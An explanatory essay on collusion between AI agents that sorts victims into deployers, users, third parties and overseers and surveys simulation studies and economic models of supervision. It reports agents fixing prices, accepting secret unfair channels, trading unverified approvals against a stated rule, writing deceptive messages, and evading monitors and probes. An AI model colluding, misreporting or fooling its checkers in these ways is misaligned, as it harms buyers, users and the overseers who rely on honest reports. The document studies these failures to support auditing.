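# Who Is Harmed When AI Agents Collude, and How Auditing Should Differ by Victim

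## AI agents, the people around them, and what counts as collusion

AI agents collude when they coordinate to serve their own objective, or that of whoever deployed them, at the expense of someone entitled to expect otherwise. Economists and lawyers have long studied collusion between humans, mostly as price-fixing between firms. AI pricing agents can keep prices high without anyone telling them to, but agents can also work together against the company that runs them, the person they are supposed to help, or the system that checks their work.

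### Agents, and how several come to work together

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and can act along the way, for example by running code, sending messages or setting prices. Most new agents run on a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. Ordinary software around the model turns its text into actions and feeds the results back in. That software can also pause for human approval, so how freely an agent acts depends partly on how someone configured it. Agents do not have to use language, and much of the older research on collusion concerns simple pricing programs that cannot produce text.

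Agents form a multi-agent system once one of them can affect what another does or knows, even if only through a shared file. Sometimes one organisation sets up a team of agents because the job splits into parts or because a spare is useful when one agent fails. Coding tools already do this, with one agent handing out work to several others. In other cases, the agents represent different people or firms and meet in a marketplace or by email. Sometimes they are separate copies of one model, each on its own task, that nobody meant to interact. Such copies may still find a way to reach each other, as agents confined to sandboxes did in a 2026 security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face.

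Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few outside software development were deliberately connecting agents to each other. Firms had plenty of agents, but these mostly came into contact through shared documents and calendars. This is one reason so much of the evidence on collusion comes from simulations.

### A company that buys through agents

Suppose a hotel chain buys its furniture and linen through AI agents. Each region has a purchasing agent that asks for quotes, haggles by email with the suppliers' sales agents, and places orders. A checking agent reads every order before the chain pays and flags the ones that look wrong.

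The chain is the deployer, which economists would call the principal, because it put the purchasing agents to work and set their objective. Each supplier is likewise the deployer of its own sales agent. A user is someone who relies on an agent without having set up the system, such as a hotel manager who types in a request for forty mattresses by March. Third parties have neither deployed nor used the agents but are still affected by them. They include a mattress maker with no agent of its own, whose quote was never fairly considered, and a guest whose room rate covers the furniture bill. Overseers include the checking agent, the human auditor who relies on its flags, regulators, and evaluators who test agents before deployment.

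### Three parts of a definition

Suppose the chain scores its purchasing agents on the share of orders they close on time. One of them settles into an arrangement with a supplier's sales agent, in which the sales agent confirms every order within a minute and the purchasing agent stops asking for rival quotes. The price gradually rises.

This example has all three parts of collusion. The agents coordinate, since each one's behaviour depends on the other's. They serve a side objective, a good on-time score for one and a high margin for the other, instead of decent mattresses at a fair price. And the chain loses money that it was entitled to expect its own agent to save. A case that lacks any of these parts is not collusion. A purchasing agent that misreads a quote can cause the same loss without coordinating with anyone. Two agents that agree on a format for delivery notes coordinate, but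 nobody is worse off. A supplier that comes second in a fair tender loses the order, but it was not entitled to it.

Collusion has no universal definition, according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey from the Cooperative AI Foundation. The survey says the word generally refers to secretive cooperation at someone else's expense. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) also requires secrecy, along with a departure from the rules the system's designer intended. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) requires rule-breaking but not secrecy. Secrecy seems the wrong test, because two suppliers that fix a price openly still take money from the buyer. Rule-breaking is a better test, though Hammond and colleagues point out that existing law may not cover some forms of AI collusion.

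The best-known formal definition, from Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, requires neither secrecy nor intent. It compares two joint policies, which are complete plans for how all the agents behave. One policy is collusive relative to the other if every colluder does better under it and every victim does worse. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, object that this assumes each agent has a known utility, a number for how well off it is, and that an LLM may have no coherent utility. They also object to fixed labels for colluders and victims, because an agent can collude in one round and be a victim in the next.

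The objection about utility is a good one. Asking what people were entitled to expect avoids it, because a contract or a law can settle that without any theory of what an LLM wants. The objection about labels matters less if one sorts episodes, rather than agents, by who lost. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason not to require that colluders profit. In one experiment, groups of agents were told to lower the whole system's result even if they did worse themselves, and some groups did so and left themselves worse off. They were pursuing a side objective, even though they gained nothing by it.

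### What collusion is not

To distinguish collusion from two other ways groups of agents fail, Hammond and colleagues ask whether we want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents have the same goals.

Agents miscoordinate when they share a goal and should cooperate but fail to. In the hotel chain, two regional agents might each order towels for the whole company. The survey's example is a driving simulation with two models, one trained to pull over to the right for an ambulance and the other to the left. They failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 trials, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. When agents with different goals should cooperate but don't, the failure is conflict. For example, a purchasing agent and a sales agent might haggle until a deal that suited both sides falls through. Agents collude when they cooperate even though somebody has good reason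 to want them not to. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as agents become more capable, but warn that conflict and collusion may get worse.

It is harder to distinguish collusion from cooperation that everyone is happy with. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) classified 2,583 emails between LLM agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses at the same location for a simulated year. Each agent was scored on its own profit, and its instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception or collusion. The researchers counted agreements on selling prices as collusion, but not joint buying. Agents that agreed to sell Coke at $3.49 were colluding, while agents that pooled an order to get cans at $1.45 instead of $1.80 were doing ordinary business. Under this rule and similar ones for lies, threats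 and manipulation, 12.6% of the emails were misaligned. About a fifth of those involved collusion, or fewer than 3% of all the emails.

The rule works because the vending agents are tiny customers of very large wholesalers, so pooling their orders hurts nobody, while the machines' customers buy directly from the colluding sellers. It would not work in every market. If our hotel chain and its largest rivals pooled their linen orders, a small weaver with no other buyers might have a real complaint.

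### Agreements in words, and without them

Explicit collusion involves a stated agreement. For example, one supplier's agent writes to another and proposes that they take turns winning the chain's orders. In tacit collusion, the agents observe and respond to each other's actions without stating an agreement. For example, two sales agents that can both see past winning bids may each learn that the other matches every price cut and often follows a price increase, and so stop cutting prices.

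Some cases fall between explicit agreement and coordination without communication. Li and colleagues count it as tacit collusion when an agent emails a competitor to say that it will raise its Coke price next week, because a reasonable competitor would read the email as an invitation. Hammond and colleagues note that the boundary may blur further for AI, since agents' behavior can also align through a common cause. Copies of one model might act alike simply because they had the same training.

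Tacit collusion is hard to recognise from results alone. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues that high prices cannot prove collusion, because collusion depends on whether an agent would respond to undercutting with price cuts deep enough to make it unprofitable. In the paper, some LLM pricing agents were trained against a rival that copied their last price, and others against a rival that cheated. When paired with their own kind, both groups earned the same profits, but only the agents trained against a cheater punished undercutting, and they did so in only four of nine training runs. On a strict reading, the pairs that never punished were not colluding, though their customers would pay the same high price as if they were.

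### Lost compared with what?

Suppose the chain now pays €214 for a mattress. Whether it has lost money, and how much, depends on the baseline, meaning what would have happened without collusion. If the purchasing agent paid €200 before the arrangement, the loss looks like €14. If the cheapest offer anywhere was €190, someone could put the loss at €24. And if foam has become more expensive in the meantime, some of the rise comes from that rather than from collusion.

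Nakamura and colleagues write this down for teams that share one goal. Let $F_n$ score how well the whole system does its intended job. A group of agents $S$ is colluding, to degree $\Delta$, if

$$F_n(x_n^{*}) - F_n(\tilde{x}_S \oplus \bar{x}_{-S}) \ge \Delta$$

where $x_n^{*}$ is the set of choices the system should have made, $\tilde{x}_S$ is what the group chose, and $\bar{x}_{-S}$ is what the other agents do when they behave normally. In words, the group's choices cost the system at least $\Delta$. Since nobody can be sure of the best possible result in a messy task, the researchers read $x_n^{*}$ as whatever the same system produces when there is no collusion. On that reading the hotel chain lost €14 at most, not €24.

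Choosing a baseline for measuring collusion requires care even in a laboratory. To see whether ordinary agents would collude unprompted, Nakamura and colleagues gave two of them a private channel and compared the outcome with runs where everyone shared a public one. But a private channel gives the pair more room to talk as well as secrecy, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the two effects. Outside the laboratory, nobody can rerun last year's orders with honest agents. Rose and colleagues first define collusion so that an agent must have acted differently because of the communication. Testing that would mean replaying events, so they then use a correlation between communication and harmful action instead.

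The right baseline also depends on the victim. For buyers in a market, it is independent competition between the sellers, and for someone who relies on the checking agent, it is the report an honest check would have produced.

### What an auditor can look at

An audit examines what agents did or tend to do, so that someone can rely on the result. It differs from a monitor, which is an automated system that watches agents and raises an alarm, and from an evaluation, which tests them in a constructed setting, usually before deployment. Idowu and colleagues describe how auditors in electricity markets and public procurement investigate suspicious patterns that monitoring has flagged.

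Three kinds of evidence are available, at least in principle. The most obvious is messages, which include both the emails between the purchasing agent and the supplier and any reasoning the agent writes down for itself before acting. The emails and the reasoning can differ. Li and colleagues found 69 emails that looked innocent although the agent's reasoning showed that it was knowingly misrepresenting something. Of the 218 emails that were flagged as misaligned and came with reasoning, only 33 had reasoning that confirmed the intent. Both numbers are minimums because the researchers saw only summaries of the reasoning.

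Actions and their results form a separate record of who got the order, at what price, and who came out ahead. Nakamura and colleagues compared this record with the messages for 19 models and found that the two often didn't match. Agents sometimes planned to collude in their messages but then acted normally, which the researchers call collusion on paper. In other runs, a pair gained at the other agents' expense while its messages looked innocent. When the pair had a private channel but no instruction to collude, its advantage over the other agents grew in 11 of the 19 models, while suspicion of its messages rose by a full point on a five-point scale in only 2. The 11 is weak evidence, because any increase counted and chance alone would produce one in about half the models. When the researchers told the pair to put its own joint reward first, 15 of the 19 models met the threshold on each measure.

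The remaining kind of evidence is inside the model, in its activations, the long lists of numbers an LLM computes as it processes text. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise patterns in activations that go with deception or collusion. Rose and colleagues put a probe on every agent and combine the scores to try to catch coordination that never shows up in writing. In one simulated environment they tested, agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. But reading activations requires access to the model's internals, which the hotel chain doesn't have for its supplier's agent.

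Who can get the evidence of collusion, and who wants to, depends a good deal on who was harmed. A chain cheated by its own purchasing agents holds the emails and order records and has a strong reason to examine them. When sales agents push up prices for everyone, Reid and colleagues observe, the deploying firm typically gains and consumers pay, so the firm has little reason to investigate even though it holds the best records. If the agent assigned to check the others is also colluding, the chain may be relying on records that the colluding agents helped to write. The coordination itself may look much the same in all these cases, so an auditor could still treat them as one problem, which raises the question of whether auditing should depend on who loses.

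## Four kinds of victim and how to tell them apart

To classify a case of collusion by victim, an auditor can ask who ended up worse off than the baseline, what that person or organisation was entitled to expect, and whether anyone with the authority to do so approved the coordination.

A victim's class depends on its relationship to the agents that colluded, so the loss alone doesn't determine it. The hotel chain might overpay by €14 a mattress because its suppliers' sales agents have agreed not to undercut each other, which makes it a third party buying in a rigged market. If it overpays by the same amount because its own purchasing agent joined the collusion and stopped asking for rival quotes, it is harmed as a deployer. A company that runs dozens of agents is still a third party if none of them was involved.

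| Victim | Baseline | What the victim could expect | Whose approval counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | The same agents doing the job with no side agreement | Agents that pursue the objective it set | The deployer's own |
| User | The advice or result a loyal agent would have delivered | Honest help, within limits the deployer has disclosed | The user's, if the user knows what is going on |
| Third party | Sellers that compete independently, or a computer system that nobody attacks | Whatever the law gives outsiders | The third party's or a public authority's, never the deployers' |
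| Overseer | The report an honest check would have produced | True and independent information | That of the people who rely on the report |

Approval only counts if it comes from someone who can give up what was lost. If the chain lets its regional agents share one supplier to save time, even though it pays slightly more, nobody has colluded against it. But it can't give up its guests' rights. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) describes similar reasoning in Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models. When the wishes of users or operators (the businesses that build on Claude) conflict with the wellbeing of outsiders, the model should act like a contractor who builds what the client wants but follows the safety codes that protect other people. The guidance also says that consent lowers the weight of a harm, as when a user puts only themselves at risk.

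It can be hard to tell whether anyone approved of what the agents did. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered agents in two four-player games a secret tool, such as a private channel to one other player, and told them it was unfair to the rest. Ten of the twelve models accepted at least 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused, but when the researchers removed the language about unfairness, Claude accepted the channel every time and Qwen 58% of the time. The researchers treat refusal as the right answer throughout, but the offer came from whoever ran the game, and an agent could reasonably take that as permission, especially under the neutral wording. The better reason to call it collusion is that the players who stood to lose had not agreed to it.

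### Cartels, shoppers and people who run their own agents

A cartel of pricing agents makes its deployers richer, and they may welcome it. Buyers lose compared with independent competition, and the deployers had no authority to accept that loss on their behalf, so the victims are third parties. Definitions based on the designer's intent don't handle this case well. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* requires a departure from the designer's intended rules, but a seller may intend the cartel. Nakamura and colleagues measure the drop in a system's intended objective, which suits the cooperative teams they study, but if that objective were the sellers' joint profit, a successful cartel would count as an improvement. The three-question test is weakest on entitlement. If the agents only watch and match each other's prices, the law may not forbid it, and then it is unclear what buyers were owed.

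A shopper chatting with a furniture shop's agent can be a third party, a user, or both in the same conversation. The agent belongs to the shop, which suggests that the shopper is a third party, but the shopper may also rely on its advice, as a user would. The distinction depends on what the shopper could reasonably expect. Someone who asks the price of a mattress is dealing with a seller, and can expect the shop to set its price independently of rivals, but can't expect loyalty. If the agent offers to find the best mattress for a bad back, it invites the shopper to rely on its judgement. So if the shop's agent has agreed with a rival's agent to keep prices up, the shopper is harmed as a third party. If it has agreed with a manufacturer's agent to recommend that manufacturer's mattresses whatever the customer needs, the shopper is harmed as a user. Where advice begins is debatable, because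 people may trust a friendly agent more than the label "sales assistant" would justify.

Sometimes the deployer is also the only user. A freelance designer might run two agents on her own laptop, one that looks for jobs and one that negotiates fees. If they work against her, she should count as a deployer, because she set their objective, can read their logs and can switch them off. The user class is for people who can't do those things, such as someone who subscribes to a ready-made shopping assistant, even if nobody else uses that copy. If the designer knowingly accepts an arrangement that harms only her, there is no victim. Reid and colleagues leave dealings between two consumers' agents out of their framework, which assumes that an organisation governs at least one of the agents.

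### When every agent neglects the same check

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied a harder case, in which agents all failed to do something without having agreed to. A project-manager agent split a job among eight coding agents, all running on the same Claude model. The job was to build a program that reads intensive-care records and decides which patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient or less, but no program could do both on these data.

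Teams gave up much more safety than a single agent did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught fell by about 59 percentage points when a team did the work. It fell by about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 36 with Opus 4.7, but by only about 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

In a real hospital, patients would have lost out, been entitled to a tested program, and approved nothing, so the case seems to pass all three questions. But the coders could not message each other, and there is no sign that any of them skipped the check because another had. The researchers instead blame diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to attempt a fix when they did notice. Once the researchers accounted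 for these three behaviours, a single agent's advantage shrank from 24 percentage points to 4 and was no longer statistically significant.

That analysis is correlational, and it held up less well on the other programming task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, where the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of five models. The remedies are better evidence, because agents that had agreed to skip a check would presumably need more than a clear assignment of responsibility. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system worked on three of the five models in the sepsis task, and adding a written safety specification made the improvement reliable across all five.

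The case lacks coordination, so it is not collusion, and sorting by victim makes sense only after an auditor has established coordination. It is easy to get this wrong. The correlational measure that Rose and colleagues fall back on counts agents' observation of each other's past actions as communication. Srinivasan and colleagues' coders shared a workspace and could read each other's files, so the whole team might count as colluding if the operator labelled a skipped test as a harmful action.

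### One arrangement, several victims

A single scheme can harm all four classes of victim. Suppose the hotel chain's checking agent joins the arrangement between the purchasing agent and the supplier, and stops flagging the inflated orders. The chain overpays, and the manager who asked for forty mattresses gets worse ones than an honest agent would have found. A rival mattress maker loses a sale it might have won, and the human auditor signs off on a record that looks clean but is false.

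An auditor can assess more than one loss, but should measure each against its own baseline and avoid counting the same money twice. If the chain recovers its €14 by raising room rates, for example, its guests bear the loss instead.

Compensation can also move a loss from one party to another. *Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) counts the 2024 Air Canada chatbot case as harm to the deployer, because the chatbot committed the airline to refund terms it had not authorised. Only one chatbot was involved, so this was not collusion, but it raises the same problem of classifying the victim. The customer who relied on the chatbot was out of pocket until a tribunal ruled against the airline. It seems better to classify by who loses before anyone pays compensation. Otherwise a court ruling could turn harm to a user into harm to a deployer, even though the agent's behaviour was the same.

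The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident also needs more than one label. Rose and colleagues describe how the agents, once they could reach each other, coordinated attacks on a third party, Hugging Face. OpenAI was both deployer and overseer because it had set the agents' goals to test their abilities. It arguably lost both a trustworthy test and control over its agents.

### Is a deceived overseer really a victim?

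One could argue that listing overseers as a separate kind of victim counts every concealed theft twice. On this view, agents fool a monitor in order to take money or cause damage somewhere else, and the victim is whoever suffers that loss or damage. If an auditor's report turns out to be false but nothing bad follows, the auditor has not been harmed, beyond perhaps some embarrassment.

The objection is partly right, because fooling a check that protects nobody harms nobody. But most checks do protect someone, and the harm to them may come much later. Suppose two AI graders give each other undeserved good marks on safety tests, and a company releases both models because of the results. On the day of release, no deployer, user or outsider has been harmed yet, but the company has made its decision on false information. If an auditor waits for an ordinary victim to appear, it may be too late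 to reverse that decision. Once someone discovers the deception, every earlier report from the same graders also becomes doubtful.

Hammond and colleagues point out that many promising ideas for making advanced AI safe depend on AI systems not cooperating with each other. One is scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge work that is too difficult or plentiful to check alone. If the systems learn to collude unnoticed, the method may fail everyone it was meant to protect.

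There are precedents for treating this as a separate kind of harm. *A Taxonomy of Collusion in Information Systems* (Armbruster, Kannengießer and colleagues) distinguishes harm to honest actors, such as customers and competitors, from damage to the integrity of the system itself. In peer-to-peer networks, for example, colluders can undermine auditing and voting, which leads to bad decisions and lets other misbehaviour go unchecked. Idowu and colleagues describe procurement rules under which bidders must certify that they have not consulted their competitors. Lying to the overseer on this certificate is a separate offence that can be charged as perjury, which is easier to prove than the cartel behind it.

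So it is reasonable to count overseers as victims, as long as any total of money lost excludes their loss. The approval question also applies to them. A company can authorise its agents to test its own checking agent by trying to get past it, but it can't authorise them to mislead a regulator.

### Other ways to sort collusion

Researchers have mostly classified collusion by something other than the victim. Hammond and colleagues classify it by the agents' incentives. Some colluding agents would normally compete, like rival sellers, while others have compatible goals from the outset and are jointly misaligned with what people want. This distinction helps designers decide which incentives to change, but it is less useful for identifying who needs protection. Two sales agents that keep prices up and two graders that go easy on each other may have much the same incentive, since each agent gains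 if the other cooperates, despite having different victims.

Idowu and colleagues distinguish market-level collusion from steganography, which means hiding a message inside innocent-looking text. A cartel that used hidden messages would belong to both categories, because a market is a setting and steganography is a technique.

Armbruster and colleagues sort collusion by its structure. From 68 academic publications and 17 legal cases they derived 19 dimensions, such as whether the agreement is explicit or tacit, how strongly the group can punish defectors, and whether membership is fixed. None of the 19 identifies who was harmed. The closest one distinguishes collusion among peers with similar roles from collusion that spans several stages of a process. The structure is still very useful to an investigator. If the members coordinate through a single intermediary, for instance, that intermediary's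 records are the place to start. The evidence comes mainly from human collusion, though. In seven of the eight legal cases that illustrate the scheme, people rather than software did the coordinating.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) sorts harm by agents in general according to its cause, starting with whether the operator intended it. If not, the agent may have misread its goal, or something in its environment may have redirected it, such as hidden instructions on a web page. The repair depends heavily on the cause, which the victim often can't see. In one of the paper's examples, a misconfigured price-monitoring agent sends another company's service millions of queries an hour. That company can see the traffic but can't tell whose account is behind it or whether it is deliberate.

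For an auditor, the strongest alternative to classifying cases by victim is probably the framework from Reid and colleagues, which sorts deployments by how far the agents fall under a common authority. One organisation may govern all the agents, several may share a set of rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with nobody in charge. Reid and colleagues identify who can act at each level. That is often what an auditor most needs to know, but it doesn't show who has been harmed. A company that governs all its agents can still find that they have overcharged its customers, misled its users or fooled its auditor.

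### Has anyone sorted agent collusion by victim?

There appears to be no published classification of agent collusion by victim, so the four classes are a tool for analysis, not an established standard. Foxabbott and colleagues include victims in their formal definition of collusion, but these victims are other agents in the same game, not customers or auditors. When Zeng and Rudzicz apply the definition, the victims are likewise the players outside the alliance.

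Other researchers classify the victims of AI harm in general. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) lists individuals, communities, institutions and non-human life. *AI Harmonics* (2025) counts incidents by who was affected, and finds that users and vulnerable groups are affected most often and investors rarely. This pattern may partly reflect who complains in public, since a company whose agents waste its money has little reason to make that public.

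Zhang and Jiang come closest, although they consider one agent at a time. They define owner-harm as an agent's action that leaves its deployer worse off than before, and argue that existing frameworks neglect it in favour of harm to users, outsiders or society. That baseline is a poor one for collusion. If a mattress is worth €230 to the hotel chain and it pays €214, the chain is better off than before, even though an honest agent would have paid €200.

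They also tested whether defences against other kinds of harm protect deployers. A safety system that combined fixed rules with an LLM check caught all 176 harmful scenarios in a benchmark of general criminal misuse, but only 4 of 27 attacks that used planted instructions to turn an agent against its deployer. Most of this gap came from rules written for particular software tools, since a general-purpose LLM with no special preparation caught 63% of the misuse scenarios and 59% of the attacks on deployers. The gap is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that a defence has to fit the victim. Whether an action was harmful did depend on the deployer. For example, forwarding an email to an outside address is routine if the company trusts the recipient and a leak otherwise.

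## When the deployer is harmed

Deployers rarely review everything their agents do, so they have the work checked, often by another agent. The check is worth little if the checker sides with the agents it is meant to check. Tirole (1985) modelled this problem for human organisations in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a working paper that became a starting point for the economics of collusion after its publication in 1986.

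### Paying the one who checks

The model has a principal who owns the result, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who gathers information the principal lacks about the agent. In Tirole's example, a worker makes pieces, some of them faulty, and a production engineer inspects a sample. The worker knows how careful he has been and the engineer knows how many pieces in the sample were faulty, but the principal sees only that the pieces arrive.

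If the principal could see everything that passed between the engineer and the worker, it could pay the engineer a flat wage and base the worker's pay on the engineer's report. The engineer would then gain nothing by lying. But a worker who would lose pay over a bad report can do the engineer favours that the principal can't see. The two do best by choosing the report that brings them the most in total and sharing the proceeds. In this extreme case the engineer's reports are worthless, and the principal would not hire an engineer.

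The supervisor becomes useful again if reporting pays better than keeping quiet. Suppose the hotel chain's checking agent finds proof that the purchasing agent padded an order. It can hide the proof but can't invent any, which economists express by calling the evidence hard. The purchasing agent would lose 10 if the proof came out, so it would pay up to 10 to keep it hidden. Secret payments are awkward to make, and models usually assume that part of their value disappears on the way. If a fifth disappears, the checking agent receives at most 8, so the chain has to offer at least 8 for the proof. Let $b$ be what hiding the proof is worth to the agent, $k$ the share of a bribe that disappears, and $s$ the reward for reporting. The chain then needs

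$$s \ge (1-k)\,b$$

The chain can also lower the reward it needs to offer. If it makes bribes harder to pay, so that half their value is lost, a reward of 5 is enough. If it makes less depend on each report, so that the purchasing agent stands to lose only 5, a reward of 4 is enough. Tirole thought the threat of collusion was one reason organisations use weaker incentives than economic theory would otherwise recommend.

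The reward need not cost much. *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (Kessler, 2000) shows that when a supervisor monitors effort and the evidence is hard, the possibility of collusion costs the principal nothing extra. The reward must be large enough to keep the purchasing agent honest, but the chain seldom has to pay it. For AI agents, the 10 and the 8 represent whatever the agents pursue, such as a score mentioned in their instructions, rather than money. A deployer can offer points for free, but it can't be sure that an agent will give them the weight assumed in the theory.

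The same numbers illustrate the collusion-proofness principle. A principal can do at least as well with rules that give its agents no reason to make side deals as it can when they make them. Suppose the purchasing agent pays a bribe of 10 and the checking agent receives 8. The chain could instead fine the purchasing agent 10 and pay the checking agent 8 for the proof. Both agents end up where the bribe would have left them, while the chain gets its proof and keeps the 2 that would have been lost between them. Someone looking for the best rules can therefore ignore any that leave room for collusion.

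The principle doesn't always hold when the checker makes mistakes. *Supervisory Efficiency and Collusion in a Multiple-Agent Hierarchy* (Che, Huang and Zhang, 2021) studies a supervisor who sometimes misreads how hard agents have worked. Rules that make such a supervisor report every reading will punish some agents who did nothing wrong, and allowing some collusion can correct these errors. Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2006) warn that a supervisor who earns 8 for a damaging report can extort an honest agent by threatening to file one. They conclude that the fight against corruption should start by making information hard to falsify. Both warnings apply to LLM checkers, which raise false alarms and can make things up. A log that the checking agent can pass on but not edit is safer than a report in its own words.

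### Colluders who keep secrets from each other

Tirole's worker and engineer know each other well enough to strike a deal. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort studied colluders who keep secrets from each other as well as from the principal. Their 2000 paper found that collusion between two similar agents does not harm the principal if their secrets are unrelated. If the secrets are closely related, the principal can still benefit because the colluders don't know each other's secrets.

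Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (2003), in *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information*, applied this idea to supervision. In their model, the supervisor knows the agent's costs only imprecisely, so he must propose a side deal without knowing how much the agent would gain from it. If he tries to keep most of that gain, he will sometimes settle for a deal that is worse for the pair as a whole. This makes collusion easier to deter, so supervision keeps some of its value.

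A supervisor can therefore become less useful by learning more. One who knows exactly what the agent knows is as useless as one who knows nothing, because the supervisor and agent then act like a single party. If this carries over to AI, a deployer should be wary of using a copy of an agent to check it and giving both the same files, since the two would have little private information that could prevent them from colluding.

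In Laffont and Martimort's (1998) model, collusion does no harm if the principal deals with each agent directly and the agents can tell it everything they know, but it may do harm when communication is limited. Many checking agents have such limited communication with their deployer because they report only "accept" or "reject".

### What a coalition costs the team

In these models, the principal knows what honest work would be worth, but a deployer of LLM agents has to find out. To measure how much collusion hurts a team, Nakamura and colleagues built tasks whose best possible score a computer can calculate. In one task, each agent claims a ticket from a list of software jobs. The team gains points for finished and urgent jobs, and loses points when an agent takes work it is bad at or two agents take the same job. In another task, hospital departments schedule patients while one agent, the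 provisioner, moves scarce supplies around.

The researchers then calculate regret, which is how far a result falls short of the best one available. The regret of the whole team is the deployer's loss. To see whether some agents do well at the expense of others, they also calculate regret for each agent $i$:

$$\delta_i = \max_{x_i} r_i(x_i \oplus \tilde{x}_{-i}) - r_i(\tilde{x})$$

Here $r_i$ is the agent's share of the score, $\tilde{x}$ is what everyone chose, and the maximum is the most the agent could have got by changing only its own choice. A coalition's advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of its members. If two colluders each missed out on 1 point and the other agents each missed out on 4, the coalition's advantage is 3.

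A coalition can gain an advantage without harming the deployer. In the hospital task, the researchers told some coalitions to favour themselves while keeping the team's total intact. When such a coalition included the provisioner, it usually gained an advantage, but team regret stayed below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as with honest agents. When the researchers told coalitions with the provisioner to do damage, team regret rose to between 0.16 and 0.3. Coalitions of departments alone were less effective because they had fewer useful actions. So if one deployer owns the whole team, an advantage is a warning sign rather than a loss, and the agent that controls shared supplies needs the closest monitoring.

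Averaged over the nineteen models in the private-channel test, the advantage of a pair with no instruction to collude rose by 0.31 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel may have had no effect on it. The effect on the messages was more reliable but still small. An LLM judge rated them 0.51 points more suspicious on a scale from 0 to 5, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71. A 2 on that scale means coordination that could be normal cooperation. In one private message printed in the paper, an agent only says which job it will take and suggests that the two avoid duplicates.

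GPT-4.1-mini may be an exception. Over fifty paired runs, the channel raised the pair's advantage by 2.18 points. But the interval runs from 0.07 to 4.30, and the researchers picked this model because it had already stood out, so they treat the result as exploratory.

Pairs of Kimi K2 agents instructed to collude made plans on their private channel but then passed up the jobs that would have helped them. The researchers let the colluders choose before everyone else, in case other agents had been taking those jobs first, but it made little difference. A deployer that read only the messages would have recorded a loss that had not occurred. It would still have had reason to worry, since a later model might carry out the same plan competently.

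Two countermeasures worked in small tests. In one, a monitor read the private channel and posted what it flagged on the public board. This cut the average advantage of pairs told to collude from 3.8 to 0.4. But the monitor was told to flag any private agreement about who takes which job, so it would probably flag a lot of honest teamwork too. In the other test, colluding agents spread a false claim that a colleague was unavailable. When every agent could see the colleague's real availability, belief in the claim fell from 8 of 40 cases to none.

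### When the bribe is only approval

Two agents that check each other's work don't need to pay bribes, because they can trade approvals. No value is lost in the trade, so $k$ is zero and the reward for reporting has to be worth the full 10. An auditor also has no payment to find, only an approval that the work might have deserved. Tirole noticed the same difficulty with people, since a defence contractor that hires an official it has dealt with can always say that it wanted the official's talent.

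A long partnership makes this worse. An agent that expects nine more approvals worth 10 each could lose up to 90 by reporting its partner today. Tirole argued that lasting relationships help people enforce side agreements, and saw this as a reason to use outside auditors and rotate supervisors.

An agent can benefit from approving its partner's work even if the partner gives nothing back. Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) set up a case like this in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*. Two agents work together for ten episodes and remember everything. In each episode, each agent does a task, such as checking a piece of code for bugs, and then accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule is to accept only after reading the partner's complete log, which typically runs to 3,000 characters or more. But each agent can send only five messages of at most 200 characters, so the agents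 can never share the complete log and should always reject under the rule. However, a verdict earns 10 points if it matches whether the work was actually correct, and the agents learn afterwards whether it did. In 93.6% of runs across ten models, the agents started accepting each other's work without the log.

*PROVE* (Luo, Fu et al., 2026) explains why. Agents running on Qwen3.6-27B, the model studied, did about 87% of their tasks correctly, so without the log, accepting earned 8.7 points on average and rejecting earned 1.3. Tirole's principal has to pay for a damaging report, but this one in effect penalizes it by 7.4 points.

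Before breaking the rule, the agents tended to relax it in private notes they kept between episodes. Of 100 Qwen agents in the original study, 98 wrote such a note before they first accepted without the log. After such a note, an agent that had been rejecting switched to accepting 64% of the time, compared with 11% after other notes.

The arithmetic implies that the temptation grows as agents get better at their jobs. On the ten task sequences Luo and colleagues used to compare ten models, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest task success, and paired Opus agents accepted each other's unverified work in 82% of episodes. But paired Gemma 4 31B agents did so in only 14%, even though the model got 86% of its tasks right, so competence can't be the whole explanation.

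### Are these pairs really colluding?

The agents in this game may not be coordinating. When Luo and colleagues paired an ordinary Qwen agent with one they had trained to insist on the log, the ordinary agent still accepted without the log 69% of the time, compared with 72.5% when paired with another ordinary agent. It kept approving a partner that hardly ever approved in return. Ordinary agents therefore seem to be learning the same shortcut from the same feedback rather than exchanging favours, much as Srinivasan and colleagues' coders all neglected the same check.

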